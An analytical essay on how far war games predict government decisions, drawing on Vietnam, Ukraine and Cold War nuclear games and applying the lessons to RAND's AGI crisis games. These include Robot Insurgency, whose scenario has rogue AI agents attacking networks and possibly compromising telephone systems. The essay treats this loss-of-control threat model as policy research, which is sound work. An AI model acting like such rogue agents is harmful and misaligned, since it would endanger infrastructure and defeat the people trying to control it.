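In 1965, as in the game, the United States began a sustained bombing campaign and North Vietnam sent more troops. The American decision is weak evidence that games can predict political decisions, because bombing was the policy the officials had come to test. North Vietnam's decision is better evidence, because an American general playing its government made the choice that its leaders later made. The team playing the communist side in 1962 had also understood its opponent's patience. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the team's explanation: "Our objective was to win even though it might take years."

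The games did change some minds. CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball both recorded that they had lost confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the United States was considering an air campaign that a recent war game had shown to be ineffective.

According to Schneider and Ganz, other senior officials, namely General Curtis LeMay, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and defence secretary Robert McNamara, attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games underrated airpower, while McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Even a game played by senior officials may therefore be a poor guide to policy, because those who dislike the result can carry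 on as before.

Retellings have also inflated the games' reputation. The Hoover Institution credits them with predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang. Players debating strategy have little basis for predicting a date months ahead. If the dates did match, the most likely explanation is the scenario's timetable and some luck.

### Ukraine, 2022

In the two weeks before Russia's invasion of February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day game of its opening phase. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with the real fighting on about the fifth day of the war. One of them had run the game, and the other two had played the Russian and Ukrainian forces.

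Much of the game's ground campaign matched the real one. The Russian player tried to reach Kyiv quickly, sent a tank army past the north of Kharkiv towards the Dnieper, and advanced fastest out of Crimea. He also held back much of Russia's firepower, hoping for a quick surrender. The real army's similar restraint surprised many Western observers, who had expected a far heavier bombardment.

The real air war went very differently from the one in the game. In the game, Russia concentrated its strikes on Ukraine's air force and air defences before sending in most of its ground troops. It lost 30 to 40 aircraft and had practically wiped out the Ukrainian air force by the third day. The real Russian forces made about as many strikes in the first 24 hours but spread them over more kinds of target and began the ground attack at the same time. On the fifth day, Ukraine was reportedly still flying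 more than 30 sorties a day.

These forecasts concern how armies would fight once a war had begun. Players can learn a lot from maps and known troop positions, and geography narrows the choices because there are only so many roads to Kyiv and only two bridges over the southern stretch of the Dnieper. The game assumed an invasion, so it could not show whether Vladimir Putin would order one, and it did not simulate the strategic level of the war. Lacey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily model how Volodymyr Zelensky's leadership would affect Ukraine's will to fight, or foresee how far he would rally Western support.

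Unlike the Ukraine game, an AGI crisis game has few fixed features comparable to rivers and bridges, and it is mostly about political choices. The Ukraine game's success in predicting the fighting is therefore little reason to trust players' choices about shutting down data centres or calling Beijing as predictions of what governments would do.

The scoring was also generous. Lacey and colleagues named two major differences between the game and events on the ground, but added that the players had discussed both. They wrote that almost everything in the war up to then had either occurred in the game or come up at length in discussion. Experienced officers can discuss dozens of possibilities in four days, so counting all of them makes a hit much easier to get than it was for Green's role-players, who had to settle on one decision.

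By the second month of the war, organisers had reopened the game to explore how the fighting might develop. The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* calls the first game "remarkably prescient" and describes a new one that particularly emphasised national resistance in a Russian-occupied Ukraine. Russia withdrew its forces from around Kyiv that spring. The second game was exploratory, so it was not a failed forecast, but people do not cite it as proof that war games work.

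### Missing misses and heeded warnings

Published reviews of failed forecasts are much rarer. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compares Russia's performance in Ukraine with eight years of RAND games, most of them about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. The real army was worse equipped, trained and supplied than the one in the games. NATO countries were also conspicuously united in helping Ukraine, although it was not a member. The comparison is imperfect, because the games assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. But it shows that a long series of games can share mistaken assumptions about an opponent.

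Most war games concern crises that never happen, so nobody can check their forecasts against real decisions. People remember the few that resemble a later event. If defence colleges and think tanks run 200 games, and each has a 5% chance of resembling a real crisis by luck, about ten will seem to have predicted one even if the method has no predictive power. Those ten are also the most likely to be written about.

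Even Green's 2002 paper opens with a story of this kind. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, role-played their competitors in a newly split electricity market. The role-played behaviour was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it. The company suffered for this, and a manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". Successes like this are more likely to be reported, because a company whose role-play was wrong has less reason to tell anyone.

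Forecasts are also harder to check when people can act on them. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. Role-play gave a 42% chance that the contract would be cancelled, compared with 12% from unaided judgement, and it was cancelled. By Green's scoring, the role-players' most common forecast was wrong, because most expected an agreement, but a 42% risk was still worth knowing about. If the two sides had taken it seriously and compromised, the contract would have survived and the warning would have looked like a false alarm. Green and Armstrong note that when people act to avoid a predicted outcome, forecasters also find it harder to learn from experience.

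The Sigma games are famous partly because Washington went on to do what had failed in them. If Johnson had seen the results and stayed out of the war, the defeat they forecast would not have happened. Similarly, an AGI game might lead a government to set up a hotline that later prevents a crisis, but a count of correct forecasts would miss that benefit.

Organisers could avoid some of these problems by recording forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Green wanted more tests on conflicts that were still unresolved. RAND could end each session by asking players what they think the real president would do and how likely that is. It could then publish all the answers, including those about smaller events that governments have since faced, such as the AI incidents of 2026. For each forecast, it would also need to record whether officials had seen it before they acted.

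## What the nuclear war games showed

American officials have played war games about nuclear crises since the 1950s. These are the closest precedent for AGI crisis games, because senior people used them to rehearse decisions about a catastrophic technology that governments had little experience of managing. They are also easier to check, because the US government has declassified many of the records and researchers can compare the players' choices with the fact that no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

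### Restraint in 26 games

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examined 26 political-military games that the US government held between 1958 and 1972. Senior political and military leaders played against imagined opponents, some with nuclear weapons and some without. Nuclear weapons were used in only two of the games.

Pauly wanted to know why the players held back. Such reasons are hard to learn from the archives of real crises, but the players debated and explained their decisions after the games, and the records preserve much of what they said. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, adds that the hypothetical setting helps with declassification. The government has less reason to withhold an argument about an imaginary war than facts about real weapons.

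Pauly looked for five kinds of reason for not using nuclear weapons. Deterrence, or fear that the enemy would retaliate, came up in twelve games. Practicality, meaning that nuclear weapons met no military need, came up in nine. The country's reputation came up in eight, ethics in three, and the precedent that nuclear use would set in one. Some games involved more than one reason. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only one in Sigma I-64, the Vietnam game. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside another reason, so nobody can tell from the records whether any of them would have been enough by itself.

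Ludvik, a political scientist in Prague, admired Pauly's study but thought it gave too little detail about the scenarios. Pauly's appendix describes one game, Polex I, only as "Poland crisis". A crisis in Poland could have started a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and players' nuclear restraint in such a war would need explaining. But the scenario might equally have resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO stood by. In that case, it would be unsurprising that players did not start a nuclear war.

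Ludvik also found roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In the game Epsilon 72, players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and that nobody could promise the conflict would stay limited. Pauly coded this as deterrence, although the first remark is about practicality. In another game, Detex, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players did not see how using them would deter further attacks. Pauly coded this as ambiguous. Counting both games under practicality would raise its total from nine to as many as eleven, against twelve for deterrence. The order of the leading reasons therefore depends on judgement calls, but ethics remains much less common than either.

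Ludvik considers the scarcity of moral argument one of the study's solid findings, and thinks it counts against the idea that a "nuclear taboo" restrained officials. I am more cautious about that inference, because players may have had moral objections they did not voice.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, describes how many people at RAND had fled the Second World War or lived through its horrors, and few took nuclear war lightly. They could find an attack abhorrent but argue against it on the grounds that it would not work. Players in an AGI game may likewise not say aloud what moves them most, so a notetaker could miss it.

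### What the restraint is worth as a prediction

The players' restraint matches what governments have done since 1945. But a forecaster who predicted "no nuclear use" in every crisis since then would have been right every time without running any games, so the games could not have predicted better.

Restraint also fits almost every theory of why nuclear weapons have gone unused. Theories based on fear of retaliation, moral revulsion or military uselessness all predict restraint in most crises, but they differ when, for example, the enemy cannot retaliate. In such cases the players' reasons are more useful for forecasting than the count of games, so the disputed codings matter.

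Nuclear weapons were used in two of the 26 games, a rate of 7.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 25%. If every real crisis had carried a 7.7% risk, the chance of getting through ten without nuclear use would be about 45% (0.923 to the power 10), and the chance of getting through twenty would be about 20%. The absence of nuclear use in crises since 1945 is therefore compatible with the rate in the games, and also with a much lower one. Historians would also disagree about how many crises to count.

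The interval accounts only for chance. It treats the 26 games as independent, though some shared designers and players. It also takes the scenarios as given, and a designer who wrote more Polish crises and fewer wars could have lowered the rate with the same players. The rate is per game, so it does not give the risk per real crisis or per year. It also does not apply to other nuclear governments, or to a president who has heard the advice and must decide whether to take it.

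Nuclear use was much more common in a more recent set of games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2024) ran a war game about Taiwan 15 times, with eight cases of nuclear use. If each case occurred in a separate run, the rate is 53%, with an interval of 27% to 79% that does not overlap with the one for Pauly's games. The players acted as operational commanders in the middle of a war and were free to recommend nuclear use, and the designers kept political factors to a minimum. CSIS said it did not address how likely nuclear use was.

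Leaving out politics may explain much of why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, examines this difference and asks what would change if scenarios included the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. Sometimes the designers write nuclear use into the scenario. In the game behind the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), the scenario includes Russian nuclear use, and the players decide whether to escalate, de-escalate, give up the issue in dispute or carry on as before. Robot Insurgency's designers likewise write the attack by AI agents into the scenario.

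### Berlin, Cuba and a joke about realism

Schelling, who helped run many of the games of the early 1960s, had expected to bring players to the brink of nuclear war easily. In a 1986 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that his first such game was meant to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. After many games, nothing much had ever happened there. The control team fed both sides misinformation to provoke more aggressive action, but this rarely worked.

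Schelling offered two explanations. He thought people who reach high positions in the US government are cautious and will not do in a game what they would consider reckless in real life. Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s were much less careful, according to Ludvik's review. Schelling's second explanation was that the Americans assumed the Soviets were similarly cautious. This is less reassuring, because Americans playing the Soviet side could then show restraint that the real Soviet government might not.

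Some lessons did not depend on how the games ended. Players often found that the speed of a response mattered more than its size. A platoon might be enough to confront Soviet forces if it arrived within 24 hours, but a later response needed a larger unit. A government can apply this lesson by keeping a platoon ready, whatever it believes about the odds of a crisis.

The designers were modest about what the games could do. In August 1961 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, circulated a plan for a weekend game about Berlin, with McGeorge Bundy, Henry Kissinger and John McNaughton among the proposed participants. In four sessions, two teams of four would write strategies covering their immediate moves and their responses to whatever the other side might do. A control team would then work out what happened when the two strategies met. The aim was to explore what each side could do.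 The description attached to *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) warned that nobody should expect such a game to "predict outcomes or test policies", because it had too many arbitrary elements and a single experience could not prove much.

The officials played from 8 to 11 September. The archive summary in the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* nevertheless gives the game's purpose as testing and analysing the American response, and omits the designers' warning. Levine feared something like this would happen when people who had not played read about a game.

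During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, McNaughton said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Pauly uses the remark as evidence that games resemble real crises. Schelling told a fuller version at Harvard in 1988, in which somebody else replied that the games only demonstrated "how unrealistic this Cuban stuff is". Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) reproduces his account.

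The first four games in Schelling's series were about Berlin, so McNaughton was probably recognising the experience of advising in a crisis, with its shortage of information and arguments about what the other side intended, rather than praising a forecast of missiles in Cuba. His remark gives some support to Pauly's use of games to study how officials reason, but it is one person's impression and is not evidence of whether players reach the same decisions as governments.

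### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the Pentagon began a much larger game, Proud Prophet, with several hundred participants and twelve days of round-the-clock play spread over seven weeks. Schelling, who had suggested the idea, directed the control team. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, reconstructs the game mostly from participants' accounts. Secretary of Defence Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved.

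The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. The Soviet side then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When its forces started to break through, Weinberger ordered limited strikes with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons. Both sides then used larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, and later strategic weapons, which were aimed at military targets but also hit cities. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Finally Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack, the last stage of NATO's doctrine, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

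This is statistically consistent with the 26 earlier games. A single run that ends in nuclear war is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%, by the formula used above for the four Robot Insurgency runs. War Room reports similar outcomes from games in 2004 and 2018, but does not say how many games from those years ended differently.

Schelling's Berlin games and Proud Prophet tested different things. Schelling's players worked out their own strategies as a crisis unfolded, while the teams in Proud Prophet were soon at war and had war plans to carry out. The Americans followed NATO doctrine from direct defence through deliberate escalation to a general nuclear response. The Soviet team followed Soviet plans as American experts understood them. The most useful result is therefore that a limited nuclear strike could end in a general war if both governments carried out those plans. The game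 does not show whether Weinberger would have given the same order with real cities at risk.

Secrecy also limited what outsiders could learn from war games. Schelling told WGBH in 1986 that the games he had known rarely came near nuclear use, but he was speaking of the early 1960s. Proud Prophet, which he had helped to run in 1983, was top secret, so anyone relying on public accounts at the time would have missed the most important counterexample.

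### What the games changed

A game can be useful without predicting anything if it changes a bad policy. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits Proud Prophet with helping to shift US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That belief had been official. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Weinberger signed guidance embracing "protracted nuclear war" in March 1982, and President Reagan signed a directive in May calling for a capability to sustain one.

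Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several strategic ideas afterwards, including early nuclear use and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They had also assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after limited American strikes, but the Soviet team did not accept one. Bracken was well placed to know, but his account is hard to check because the Pentagon has released the after-action report only in heavily redacted form, without the findings or their implications for policy. The game plausibly influenced Weinberger, partly because he made the decisions himself and did not need anyone to report the results to him, but it is unclear how much.

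The evidence for RAND's best-known claim is weaker. RAND Europe's 2020 brochure *A focus on gaming for research* states, without giving a source, that the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow "arose from a RAND game in 1961". Miller (2020) reports that people had raised the idea without success as early as 1958. According to *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, from the reference publisher Gale, a presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved.

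The Berlin game could have contributed to the task force's recommendation, since RAND was trying it out that summer. On 25 September, two weeks after officials played the game at Camp David, President Kennedy presented the United Nations with measures to reduce the risk of war. The timing is consistent with the game having had an influence, but governments had been discussing such measures for years. As FAS's *Hotline* recounts, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides met about them in Geneva in 1958.

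A game may have helped keep the idea of an emergency link under discussion, but it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to overcome the objections and get the line built. The United States proposed the link on 12 December 1962, and Moscow had agreed by the following summer.

One of the firmest requests from Robot Insurgency's players was for a back channel to Beijing. The history of the hotline suggests that a good idea from a game may not be adopted until a crisis makes it urgent, which could be too late in an AGI crisis. A back channel also might not prevent escalation. In Proud Prophet, the two sides had a working hotline and escalated anyway. Americans played the Soviet team, so the game is poor evidence about Moscow, but it does show that opponents can talk throughout a crisis without trusting what they hear.

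### How AGI games compare

The nuclear players knew what a nuclear bomb does from the bombing of two cities and years of testing, so officials could agree about the damage to an airfield even when they disagreed about the Soviet reply. When players said that nuclear weapons would not help, they were reasoning partly from facts that would have held in a real war. Players in RAND's AGI games have to rely on a briefing for the effects of AI agents. If real agents spread more slowly than in the briefing, or turn out to be easy to switch off, much of the players' reasoning will no longer apply. Their worries about how China would react to an American move may carry over better, because they are about governments the players know.

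By 1983 NATO also had a settled doctrine, which the players could follow and the game could discredit. Players in AGI games have no comparable doctrine and repeatedly ask for playbooks. A playbook would make a government's behaviour somewhat easier to predict, but probably less than the players hope. Schelling described a game in which American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that divided a crisis into stages, with decisions fixed in advance for each. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the agreement's main effect had been to make them debate which stage they were in instead of what to do next. A plan for shutting down data centres at a certain level of danger could produce the same dispute, made harder by experts' disagreement about how to measure the danger.

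Serving principals took part in some of the best-known nuclear games. Robert Kennedy, then attorney general, was the highest-ranking participant at Camp David, and Weinberger made the decisions in Proud Prophet. RAND's AGI committees mix officials and analysts, and in the European games senior officials have played ministers. Participants in nuclear games have become less senior since the Cold War. Anderson, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (2022) that senior civilians seldom play and that a colonel, or someone more junior, often stands in for them. Anderson also notes that Congress now requires two senior defence officials to join an annual nuclear exercise.

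RAND alone had completed 52 runs of its AGI games by October 2025, twice as many as Pauly studied, and it has run some scenarios more than once, which makes the groups easier to compare. But Pauly's games span fourteen years and four presidencies, and a pattern that lasts through changes of government and weaponry is more likely to hold for officials in general. RAND's series began in about late 2024, and its first players were responding to AI systems that are already well out of date.

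The largest gap is in the published record. Ludvik could challenge the coding of Epsilon 72 because Pauly had put the players' words in an appendix. RAND reports themes from its AGI games without vote counts or transcripts, so an outside reader cannot recode a session or find the players who disagreed. RAND could publish anonymised transcripts without waiting decades for declassification if the players agreed and nobody had discussed classified material. Some officials might then speak less freely, but researchers could compare the arguments in these games with those that officials make in real AI incidents.

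## Who plays, and whom they stand for

Caspar Weinberger was secretary of defence when he made the American decisions in Proud Prophet, and he would have advised the president in a real war at the time. Few players in AGI games have held a job like his. How well their choices predict a cabinet's therefore depends on the game's external validity, the degree to which its results hold for other people and settings.

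Differences between players and officials matter only if they would change the choices the game is about. Green's students predicted the decisions of executives and governments fairly well, though they were not much like the people who made those decisions.

### The fifty players of Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues report who took part in each of their four runs. Their "principals" and "staff" include both current and former officials.

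| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 14% were principals. But the mix varied so much between runs that these totals describe none of them well. Everyone in run 4 came from government. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts. The cabinet in run 3 consisted of nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one government staff member.

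For someone interested in officials, then, RAND has only one run, not four. By the formula used earlier, this cuts the 95% lower bound on a unanimous choice from 47% to 5%. The other three runs still help show which findings do not depend on who is playing. All four groups wanted faster attribution and cooperation with China against rogue agents, so analysts and officials seem to agree on both. Other points, such as the danger that the agents had compromised the telephone networks, came up in only one or two runs. If RAND said which runs these were, readers could see whether the officials had noticed something the analysts missed.

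The label "principal" is also somewhat generous. The most senior former officials Smith and colleagues mention are deputy secretaries, who normally sit on the Deputies Committee, one level below the committee the game simulates. In two of the runs, principals played roles they knew from direct experience. The current officials were mostly civilians, a mix of political appointees and civil servants in mid-level and senior posts.

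Smith and colleagues at RAND wanted a broad range of players because the effects of AGI are so uncertain, and people with different backgrounds may notice different problems. That suits a team collecting issues and ideas for playbooks. A junior analyst can spot a missing capability as well as a deputy secretary can, and perhaps better if the analyst knows more about AI. But such a broad mix is less useful for estimating what a cabinet would choose, and a larger sample would not fix this by itself. Viral Uplift had 119 players, but Shenk and colleagues drew them from a similar mixture of senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

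### How people get invited

RAND's team first invited current and former officials whose offices did significant work on AI policy, then people from agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect. After that, it followed up recommendations from earlier invitees, approached policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, and took suggestions from RAND's own AI policy experts. It invited the analysts for their knowledge of AI and its security implications.

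Each of these steps favours people who already think AI is important. Recommendations strengthen the effect, since people who work on AI policy tend to know others who do. Invitees also decide whether to come, and an official who considers rogue AI agents a fantasy is less likely to spend two hours on a game about them.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one in five officials is very worried about losing control of AI, and worried officials accept an invitation 60% of the time while the others accept 20% of the time. If 100 officials are invited, 12 worried ones and 16 others will come, so worried officials will be 43% of the players, more than double their share of those invited. Their share would be higher still if the organisers had started from a list on which worried officials were already over-represented.

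A real Principals Committee contains whoever holds the relevant offices, and some of them will have ignored AI until the day of the crisis. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately mixed technical experts with non-technical policymakers, but they describe the policymakers as interested in AI too. Officials who have never thought about AI, and who may resent being told about it by specialists, are probably the hardest to recruit and could be among the most important participants.

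The players may also not have represented every relevant department. Smith and colleagues say they invited current officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. They don't mention the Department of Homeland Security, although the players relied on its standard list of infrastructure sectors when they could not work out what to shut down. An official from that department might have known what to do next. The players' ignorance could therefore be due partly to who was invited and only partly to what the government knows.

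One advantage of recruiting through AI policy circles is that the people RAND invites are likely to resemble the staff who would prepare a cabinet's options in an AI emergency. In a crisis, cabinet members usually choose among options their staffs have prepared. The games may therefore be a better guide to the options a cabinet would be given than to the one it would choose.

### Senior officials playing ministers

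All the players in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe were senior officials. Between 45 and 60 took part over the three sessions, compared with 17 current and former officials across all four runs of Robot Insurgency. RAND Europe developed the European exercises with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

These officials reported some things they knew about their own governments. They said national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had no independent way to judge the fictional model's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Analysts could guess at such gaps, but senior officials are much better placed to know about them, and a government can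 start to close them without forecasting how a crisis would go.

The officials also discussed the politics of acting against a company that their own government had publicly backed and funded. The government would have to admit a failure and accept economic losses from acting against a strategic asset. The designers had written this dilemma into the scenario, so it is not surprising that the officials raised it. Still, people who have had to defend an awkward decision to a minister probably know better than outsiders how much such embarrassment affects what governments do.

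In all three countries, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem when they could have been responding to it. Because they actually did this, it is better evidence than an opinion about what they would do. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. Schelling's players had such an agreement and still argued about which stage they were in, so agreeing on thresholds may help less than the officials hoped.

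With one session in each country, nobody can say how much of the result was due to the particular people who came. Senior civil servants also differ from the ministers they were playing, who have a party, a seat to defend and often little background in the subject. Civil servants watch ministers closely and may be able to imitate them, but Green and Armstrong's "role thinking" experiments give reason to doubt that people can predict a decision by imagining themselves in someone else's job.

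The biggest gap is the president, whom RAND's committee advises but who never appears in the game. No sampling method can fix this, because there is only one president at a time and presidents differ from one another far more than civil servants do. An average over many players could describe a typical adviser fairly well and still be useless for predicting a decision that depends on one person's temperament.

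When players only advise the president, designers have to script any action they need the president to take. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats. Scripting this let the researchers give every team the same problem.

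Officials in a game also have to guess what voters would accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite and 13,687 members of the public. The elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. A player who argues that Americans would never support a joint effort with other countries against rogue AI may well be wrong about Americans. But a real official would probably make the same mistake, so the argument could still be a good guide to what the government would do, though a poor guide to how the public would react.

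### When seniority matters

Some evidence suggests that senior people play differently. Pauly found the officials in the nuclear games much more cautious than Stanford students, and Ludvik concludes that researchers should not assume that public surveys reflect decision-makers' views. Some of the senior players, such as McGeorge Bundy, also took part in real crises in which nuclear use was possible, so they differed little from the officials they stood for.

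Other research finds that the differences between elites and the public are mostly small. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. In each one, researchers varied what participants read and measured how much their answers shifted. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the shifts among elites and the public differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons. Making that many comparisons produces some false positives by chance, and after Kertzer corrected for this, 19 (12%) remained significant.

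Kertzer also compared the two groups' opinions, using surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between elite and public attitudes ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the range was 0.76 to 0.90. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his abstract, which attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than to the elites' expertise. The blog's own claim, that elites argue from the biases of their class and background, goes further than Kertzer's, which covers only "many" of the gaps. If he is broadly right, a senior analyst in Washington with a similar education and background to a deputy secretary may be a reasonable stand-in for one on many questions.

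The experimental half of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Guntermann and Lenz found that only 28 of the treatments they examined had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. When a change in wording moves nobody, elites and the public appear to respond alike, but we can't tell how either would respond to a change that mattered. The two groups responded significantly differently to 43% of the treatments that moved the public and 63% of those that moved elites. These percentages come from few cases, and they may be too high because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly makes a contrast with the other more likely. Guntermann and Lenz thought political scientists would need more experiments with real effects before anyone could be confident that elites and the public respond similarly.

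Kertzer could be right about responses and Pauly about caution, because they measured different things. Suppose that learning who attacked raises the share of games in which officials recommend a military strike from 10% to 30%, and the share in which students do from 40% to 60%. The students are far more aggressive, but learning the attacker's identity adds 20 percentage points in both groups. Similarly, two groups' attitudes can be highly correlated even if one group is more hawkish on every question.

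RAND's plan to replay Robot Insurgency with rapid attribution is a comparison of the kind Kertzer studied. Analysts could be adequate players for it if officials would react to the attribution in roughly the same way. Estimating how often a cabinet would order a strike requires players who are about as cautious as its members. Pauly's comparison is the more relevant warning there, and it would be a mistake to apply a rate from junior analysts to cabinet secretaries.

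One problem with Pauly's comparison is that officials and students differ in more than rank. Schelling thought cautious people rise to high office, but the officials were also older and playing in front of colleagues whose good opinion they needed. Former officials who no longer need that approval might be bolder. Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* lists sample bias as a weakness of traditional war games and the difference between elite and non-elite play as an open question. Organisers of AGI games could help answer it by giving the same scenario to several groups of officials and several groups of analysts.

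### Nobody to play Beijing

All the players in Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots advise the American president. Two Moonshots opens with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government help. According to Predd and colleagues, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Because no player represented Beijing, nobody in the room could reject that understanding or demand something in return.

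Organisers could put Americans on a Chinese team, as the Pentagon did with the Soviet side in its nuclear games, which would bring back some of the bluffing and surprise that Schelling valued. But the team's moves would be evidence of what Americans believe about China. Those beliefs help predict Washington's first move, because a real president also acts on American beliefs about China, but they are much less useful for predicting the exchange of replies with Beijing that would make up most of the crisis.

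The game run by Lamparth and colleagues suggests how much the opponent's behaviour matters. They randomly varied how accurate the AI-enabled weapon was, how well its crew was trained, and whether China tried to escalate or to keep things as they were. Accuracy and training had no detectable effect on the decisions they were meant to influence, but China's posture, which people in Beijing would control in a real crisis, clearly changed what the experts chose.

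Retired Chinese officials could tell an American team that a move it thought defensive looked like preparation for an attack, which an American playing China might never think of. A joint game could also test the back channel that Robot Insurgency's players wanted, by checking whether both sides understood a message in the same way. But it would still have a sampling problem, because the Chinese government would probably influence who attended. The Chinese players might also use the game to send Washington a signal instead of showing how China would act in a crisis.

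Companies are often missing too, although they would have much of the technical knowledge in an AGI crisis. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector and that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks. The European officials depended on a developer whose behaviour was written into the scenario. Some military exercises have included companies. Breaking Defense reports that executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command in an Army exercise about an AI-driven attack on military networks in 2027. Executives know what their engineers could do quickly, but they also have a commercial interest in how the government sees their industry, which could affect what they offer in a game.

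In the CSIS exercise Red Kraken, an AI agent played China. The agent and the members of Congress playing Washington each divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and a side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. As the Americans spread their defences, it moved to the software and data that shipping companies rely on.

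CSIS says the exercise showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. But the agent's attacks resembled past Chinese operations because it had trained on records of more than 150 of them, so the resemblance cannot show that it would predict a new one. A good attacker of any nationality might also have chosen the undefended targets. The exercise revealed where the American team had left gaps, which is useful to know whoever the attacker is. It gave little evidence about whether Beijing would launch such an attack, because the scenario assumed that it would.

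### AI models as players

Cabinet secretaries have little time for war games. If language models made the same choices as officials, organisers could use them to run thousands of games without depending on who agreed to play. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing models with human experts in the same game and by having models play each other.

Lamparth and colleagues ran their war game with 48 human teams and also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of six players. In each simulated game, a single model wrote the whole team's discussion and then gave the team's decision. The researchers ran 80 of these games for each set-up.

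Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. The count can be misleading, because some actions matter more than others. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two later models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

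The models were worse at imitating how people reach decisions. Their simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to each other, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement did not help. Longer discussions generally made the decisions more aggressive and increased the number of actions chosen.

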